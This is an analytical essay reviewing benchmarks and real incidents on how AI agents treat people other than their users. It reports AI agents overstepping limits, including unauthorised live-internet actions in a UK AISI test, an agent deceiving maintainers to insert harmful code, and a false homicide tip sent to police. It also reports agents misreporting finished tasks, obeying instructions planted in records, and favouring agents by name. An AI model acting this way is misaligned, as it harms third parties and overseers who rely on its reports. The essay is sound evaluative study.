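In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* names five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets. OpenAI took this approach because it thinks more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

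Both documents leave the model to judge how much weight each gain or loss gets. The factors against Ana's booking are that the harm is likely, Chloe did not consent to it, and the agent caused it directly. But the harm is also small, and someone else might have taken the room anyway. The constitution's list does not specify how many one-cent losses equal Chloe's $30 loss, or whether her loss should count for more because her income is low.

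A model following a list of considerations can take into account facts that nobody wrote a term for, such as that Chloe uses a wheelchair or that the gym-goer on the waiting list already had a place. But two models could follow the same list carefully and reach different decisions about the booking, and an evaluator can't check either decision by recalculating it, as they could with a sum. To find out what weights a model uses, an evaluator has to give it many cases that differ in one respect at a time, such as the size of the loss or the number of people who bear it, and record when its decision changes.

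## How AI agents have treated other people's interests

Researchers can vary one detail at a time most easily in a simulation, where they decide who can gain and who can lose. Several groups have built such simulations, which differ in whose gains and losses they count. This difference affects which agents appear to behave well.

### Output and equality

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, put a language model in charge of handing out work. The model assigns questions one at a time to 12 recipients, which are smaller language models standing in for workers of different ability. If a recipient gets a question wrong, the model can pass it to another. The researchers built 63 cases of 50 questions each, and grouped the questions so that the same recipients tend to do best throughout a case. The model must therefore keep choosing between giving work to the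 ablest recipients and spreading it around. Its score is:

score = (1 − Gini) × return on investment

The *Gini coefficient* measures inequality. It is 0 if every recipient gets the same number of questions and close to 1 if one of many recipients gets them all. If one of two recipients gets three questions and the other gets one, it is 0.25. The return on investment is the number of correct answers divided by the cost of producing all the answers. Longer answers cost more.

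Shi and colleagues tested 20 models and compared them with simple rules. The table shows the best and worst models and three of the rules. The scores differ slightly from the product of the two columns before them, probably because they are averages over the cases.

| Who or what assigns the work | Equality (1 − Gini) | Return | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.959 | 38.90 | 36.46 |
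| Rule: choose from the recipients with the highest returns | 0.250 | 122.19 | 31.24 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.89 | 30.13 |
| Rule: choose at random | 0.817 | 33.80 | 27.63 |
| GPT-5-High, the worst model | 0.415 | 44.26 | 17.97 |

Only five of the 20 models scored higher than random choice. Another rule, choosing among the six recipients with the highest returns, scored 17.01, lower than every model.

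Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models are strongly utilitarian, favouring total output over equality. Poor allocation explains the results at least as well. GPT-5-High did worse than DeepSeek-V3-0324 on both equality and output, so its unequal choices did not produce extra output. No model's return exceeded 70, while the rule that simply pursued high returns reached 122. The models may have been at a disadvantage because they could see only the three most recent rounds. Their choices were also easy to sway. Limiting how much text they could generate made their choices less equal, and threats or temptations in the prompt made them more equal.

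The test counts each question a recipient gets as a welfare gain, even if the recipient fails to answer it. That makes sense if work is an opportunity but not if it is a chore. The models tested date from 2025, and newer ones may allocate work better.

### What a model gives up for others

A score for equality does not show what a model would sacrifice to achieve it. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated this from the choices of three models with about 30 billion parameters each: Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8. They assumed that a model values an outcome as follows:

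value = m × [(1 − a) × own payoff + a × other player's payoff] − q × payoff gap + e × environmental outcome

The weights m, q and e show how strongly money, equality and the environment affect the model's choices, and their absolute values add up to 1. The weight a is the share of m that applies to the other player's money. If m is 0.8, e is 0.2 and the other two are zero, the model would give up at most 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 tokens for one unit of environmental benefit. If q were 0.2 and e zero, it would give up at most the same amount to shrink the payoff gap by one token.

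The models played three games against a scripted partner whose rule they knew. In the first, each player gets ten tokens a round and can put some into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns less than one token to the player who gave it but more than one to the two players combined. In the second, the players risk losing part of their tokens unless they contribute enough together. In the third, they draw on a shared stock that collapses if they take too much. Each choice also has a stated effect on the environment, which never adds to anyone's payoff. The researchers allowed for short-sighted planning and random errors so that a model would not look selfish just because it played badly.

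The models also took 15 tests, adapted from or modelled on tests economists use with people, in which the model simply chooses how to divide money or how much to pay for an environmental cause.

| Weight | One-off tests | Games |
|---|---|---|
| Other player's payoff (a) | About equal to the model's own | Close to zero |
| Environment (e) | High | Lower in every game, and close to zero for all three models in the shared-stock game |
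| Payoff gap (q) | Close to zero | Close to zero |

In the games, the models gave up almost nothing to narrow the payoff gap, to help their partner or, in the shared-stock game, to protect the environment. Even in the last round, when there was nothing left to plan, they earned more for themselves than their answers in the one-off tests predicted, so poor planning doesn't explain the difference. A model may treat a game as something to win, which would make the games a harsher test than a real errand. But an agent competing for a hotel room is also in something like a game, so its generosity in a survey is weak evidence about how it would treat Chloe.

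Instructions changed the results a great deal. Abels and colleagues described different priorities to the models in words. When told to care only about their own payoff, the models had an average estimated *a* of 0.05 in the games, compared with 0.93 when told to care only about the other player's. Intermediate instructions worked less well, as descriptions meant to produce weights on money of one third and one half led to estimates of 0.47 and 0.48. A developer can therefore tell an agent to consider other people, but may not be able to control through wording how much weight it gives them. The researchers tested only one wording for each set of priorities, so other wordings might work better.

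### The user's share of a deal

Tests of bargaining usually count only one side's gain. Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* has an agent buy a product or arrange a meeting for its user. If the user would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60, a price of $98 gives the user $2 of the $40 available, and the agent scores 2 / 40 = 0.05. A second score compares each of the agent's steps with what a competent negotiator would have done, to distinguish skill from luck.

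Microsoft tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, with Gemini 3 Flash always playing the other side. The agents almost always closed the deal or booked the meeting. But when buying, they all scored at or near zero, so nearly the whole gain went to the seller. GPT-4.1 bargained carelessly in 95% of purchases, while the other three mostly bargained carefully but still got poor prices. Telling agents to push for the best outcome raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.12 for purchases and 0.21 for meetings, but barely helped GPT-4.1.

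These agents served their users badly, but an evaluator who added up both sides' gains would give them a nearly perfect score, because any agreed price produces the same total gain of $40 and only a failure to agree would lose it. Microsoft's score instead rises with every dollar the agent takes from the seller, even if the seller is much poorer than the user.

The meeting task also rules out outcomes that suit everyone. The researchers gave the other person exactly the opposite preferences to the user's, so the best time for one is the worst for the other. Real calendars often contain an hour that both people like, but the task doesn't test whether an agent can find it. The researchers recognise that pushing too hard can damage a relationship the user values, but this still treats the other person's interests as important only because they affect the user.

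Newer bargaining tests have mostly focused on the agent's own side. *TERMS Bench* ran 13 agents through the same 1,800 simulated negotiations and scored them on how much of the available gain they won. In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-5 matched or outperformed trained business-school students in scenarios from a negotiation course. Depending on the setting, a counterparty may therefore face an agent that gives too much away or one that takes too much.

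*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, compared how 216 people, several language models and some purpose-built statistical agents bargained in the same multiplayer games. The statistical agents gained the most, by making aggressive offers that others often rejected. People and language models achieved similar total gains within their own groups, but in different ways. The language models made cautious, generous offers, which other language models usually accepted. People's offers followed norms of fairness, and others rejected them more often.

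The similar totals within each group don't show that language models bargain much as people do, and they are weak evidence of how a person would fare if a model bargained for them against a tougher opponent. An agent that habitually concedes loses little against others that do the same, but it could lose a good deal against one that does not. Project Deal, in which weaker agents got worse prices, is better evidence of how the person would fare.

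### Effects outside the task

Ordinary agent benchmarks score little besides task completion. Their simulated worlds usually contain few records beyond those the task needs, so an agent's actions can affect hardly anyone else. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) presents BACKDROP, a test that scores more than task completion and adds records the task doesn't need. Its 618 tasks take place in a simulated world of nine apps for things such as email and payments. The researchers ran each task with nothing added, then with one everyday problem at a time, and finally with all the problems that suited the task together.

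Two graders checked every run. The original grader decided whether the agent had completed the task, and the second looked for seven kinds of failure, including irreversible effects outside the scope of the task and false reports of success. A run can pass the first grader and still fail the second. The table gives averages for 16 models. Because not every problem suited every task, the rows cover slightly different sets of tasks.

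| Problem added | Runs that completed the task | Runs with an irreversible effect outside it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | 1.5% |
| Someone other than the user asks for a change to the task | 37.7% | 1.9% |
| A record contains an instruction to do something else | 62.8% | 5.9% |
| A message asks for a change in an app the task does not involve | 53.6% | 25.2% |
| An error hides whether an action went through | 56.6% | 3.5% |
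| All of them | 31.3% | 20.0% |

The strongest models had the largest drops in task completion. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 96.6% of its tasks with nothing added and 56.0% with everything added. GPT-6 Astra held up best, falling from 90.8% to 72.5%. Models that did well with nothing added were also more likely to come across the added messages, because they read more of the records.

The researchers designed some of the messages to invite side effects, so the 20% is not an estimate of how often agents cause them in normal use. The 1.5% may be closer, although it comes from an environment with little to disturb. Even at that rate, an agent would cause irreversible side effects in 15,000 of every million tasks.

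Users would often not know that something had gone wrong. In 61.4% of runs with all the problems present, agents falsely reported finishing a task or claimed an action they had never taken, compared with 27.4% of runs with none of the problems. A user who believes such a report has no reason to apologise to anyone or undo the damage.

BACKDROP measures side effects separately from task success, but it doesn't measure anyone's welfare. An unwanted email and an unwanted payment each count as one side effect, regardless of who is harmed. Harm done through the task itself isn't counted. When agents obeyed someone who had no right to change the task, such as by redirecting a payment, BACKDROP mostly recorded this as task failure, and the side effect rate rose only from 1.5% to 1.9%. Ana's booking would not be flagged, because getting the room was the task.

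An agent also fails the test if it gives way to anyone other than its user. That is right for the cases Lia and Roy Dipta built, where the other person has no authority over the user's choice. But sometimes another person's request should change what an agent does, for example when a neighbour writes that the parking space the agent is about to book is reserved for a disabled driver. A test of how agents treat others would need both kinds of case, or agents could pass it by ignoring everyone except their users.

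### Regard for other AI systems

Agents increasingly deal with other agents, and how they treat each other can affect the people they represent. In *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, a study from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026) tested whether models act as if other AI systems could be better or worse off. They put five models into seven work situations. In one, a model has just enough places in a shared computing queue to finish its jobs before a deadline. Another agent then arrives and cannot run anything unless the model gives up some of those places. In a different situation, the model manages another agent that receives hostile comments on its code, and the researchers record whether the model comforts the agent or complains about the reviewer.

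On average, Claude Opus 4.8 showed such regard in 38% of cases, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Kimi K3 in 27% to 32%. Claude offered comfort more readily than practical help, while GPT-5.5 did the opposite. Grok almost never comforted anyone but gave up its places in the queue more readily than any of the others.

Some of the variation is what one would expect from real concern. Claude helped more when the other agent expressed more distress, and less when helping meant leaving other work undone. When it designed experiments on other models, it voiced more concern about larger models. These patterns don't prove that concern caused the behaviour, because Claude may have learned from human writing that people comfort someone who sounds upset.

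Claude and Gemini also showed more regard for models from their own family, and Grok showed less for other copies of Grok. To find out why, Cassel and colleagues varied the name Claude saw independently of the actual model. In a resource-sharing task, Claude shared with GPT-5.5 51% of the time when GPT-5.5 was labeled Opus 4.8, and with Opus 4.8 15% of the time when Opus 4.8 was labeled GPT-5.5. Of the two, only the name had a significant effect. Beliefs about ability do not seem to explain this, since Claude rated the two models as about equally capable.

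The bias could harm people even if no AI system has any welfare. Cassel and colleagues give the example of a lender whose agent deals with agents sent by customers. If the lender's agent approved 51 of every 100 requests from agents named Claude, but only 15 of every 100 from agents named GPT acting for equally good applicants, 36 more of every 100 customers in the second group would go without a loan because of the assistant they used.

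These customers would have trouble discovering the reason. Claude usually said it was maximising efficiency when it shared with an agent that carried its own name, and focusing on its task when it refused an agent with another name. Someone investigating a complaint would find nothing wrong in these explanations, but could detect the bias by comparing Claude's decisions on identical requests made under different names.

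The 36-point gap comes from a single situation. Averaged across all seven situations, models treated their own family and others differently by up to 13 points. Claude's bias appeared in five of the seven, but the researchers could not reproduce it in one of those five.

A model that gives up its places in the queue to another agent also delays the work of whoever assigned it the jobs, and that person did not agree to this. An evaluator should count the delay as a loss to the principal. Whether anything offsets that loss depends mainly on who was waiting for the other agent's results, because the benefit to the other agent itself is so uncertain.

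### A test that reached a real software project

In July 2026, agents in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, acted against people outside the test. AISI had given seven models a security puzzle to solve on a simulated network. It had left internet access on and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project and deceived people in the attempt. One of the project's maintainers rejected the code.

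AISI judged each action by its potential to cause real-world harm. It found no evidence that any harm had resulted, but acknowledges that some actions had a limited effect outside the test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Mythos 5 took actions that "impacted real people and organizations" in nine of its 43 runs. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, lists software developers, maintainers and users of the code-hosting site GitHub as allegedly harmed.

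These accounts can all be accurate because they use different standards. AISI's finding is mainly about the damage the agents' attempts could have done if they had worked. Comparing the outcome with what would have happened without the test gives a longer list of harms.

| Party | What happened | Loss compared with no test |
|---|---|---|
| The maintainer | Checked and refused the code while the agent tried to win approval by deception | Time, and being deceived |
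| Other people the agent contacted | Received deceptive messages, and at least one person examined the code safely | Time, and being deceived |
| GitHub | Helped remove what the agent had left behind and notify users | Staff time |
| The project's users | Never received the code | None in the end, but they had faced a risk |

The lost time was probably modest, though AISI's summary includes no estimate. If welfare means getting what one wants, being deceived is also a loss in itself, since few people want strangers to deceive them.

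An account based only on results leaves out the risk to the project's users. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people being watchful. Suppose there was a 5% chance that the maintainer would miss the problem, and that 10,000 users would then have lost $100 each. The expected loss was 0.05 × 10,000 × $100 = $50,000, although the users actually lost nothing. The decision whether to run such a test again should use the expected loss, while decisions about whom to compensate should start with the time that people actually lost.

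AISI ran the test and Anthropic built the model responsible for most of the actions, so both were judging an incident they had a part in. AISI said it planned to arrange an outside review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. AISI also disclosed the incident fairly quickly. The actions took place between 25 and 28 July, and by 4 August, when it published its report, it had told GitHub, helped notify the users involved and contacted other affected parties.

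### Unintended actions on real websites

*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 9 October 2026) describes more cases. During tests and internal work, Claude models submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions on data, and exploited a basic software flaw on a server. Some of the sites belonged to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic concluded that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe "from an alignment and security perspective" than incidents it had reported earlier.

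That comparison ranks the incidents by what they reveal about the models. It is not a baseline for harm, because an action milder than an earlier one can still leave someone worse off than no action would have. Anthropic also made the judgement itself. It did not name the organisations, partly because they asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names, outsiders cannot ask the organisations how the incidents affected them.

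The choice of baseline matters most for the data, some of which was available only for a fee. Suppose a site charges $20 and the agent gets the data without paying. Compared with what would otherwise have happened, the owner lost $20 if the agent would have paid and nothing if it would have given up. But the owner was entitled to $20 from anyone who used the data, so on a baseline of rights the loss is $20 either way. An evaluator who reports no loss has assumed that the agent would have given up.

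In the best-documented case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On 18 July, the model filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, falsely stating that it might have information about one of them. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

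Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the site had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, so detectives lost no time to it in July. The police still objected, saying that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families and investigators". They judged the action partly by what it put at risk, while Anthropic used "minimal" to describe what had happened.

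Some harms arose only later. After Anthropic told the police about the tip, the police had to search their records for it, confirm what had happened to it and respond to the press. Relatives of murder victims may have learned from the news that an AI agent had made up evidence on a site meant to help them. Nobody seems to have asked the relatives how this affected them. Sending the tip had almost no benefit to offset these harms, since it was only an example task and no user wanted it sent.

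Late notice could have made this kind of mistake far more harmful. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) dates Anthropic's notice to the police to 7 October, 81 days after the tip. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny. The delay probably did little harm because the spam filter had caught the tip. If the filter had missed it, detectives could have spent up to 81 days pursuing a false lead or questioning someone who had nothing to do with the murder.

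An outsider could check a claim of minimal impact more easily if incident reports listed every affected party, the hours each spent dealing with the action, any money lost, when the agent acted, and when each party found out. The reports could give these details without naming the parties. If a company does not know how many hours an agency spent, it can ask the agency when notifying it.
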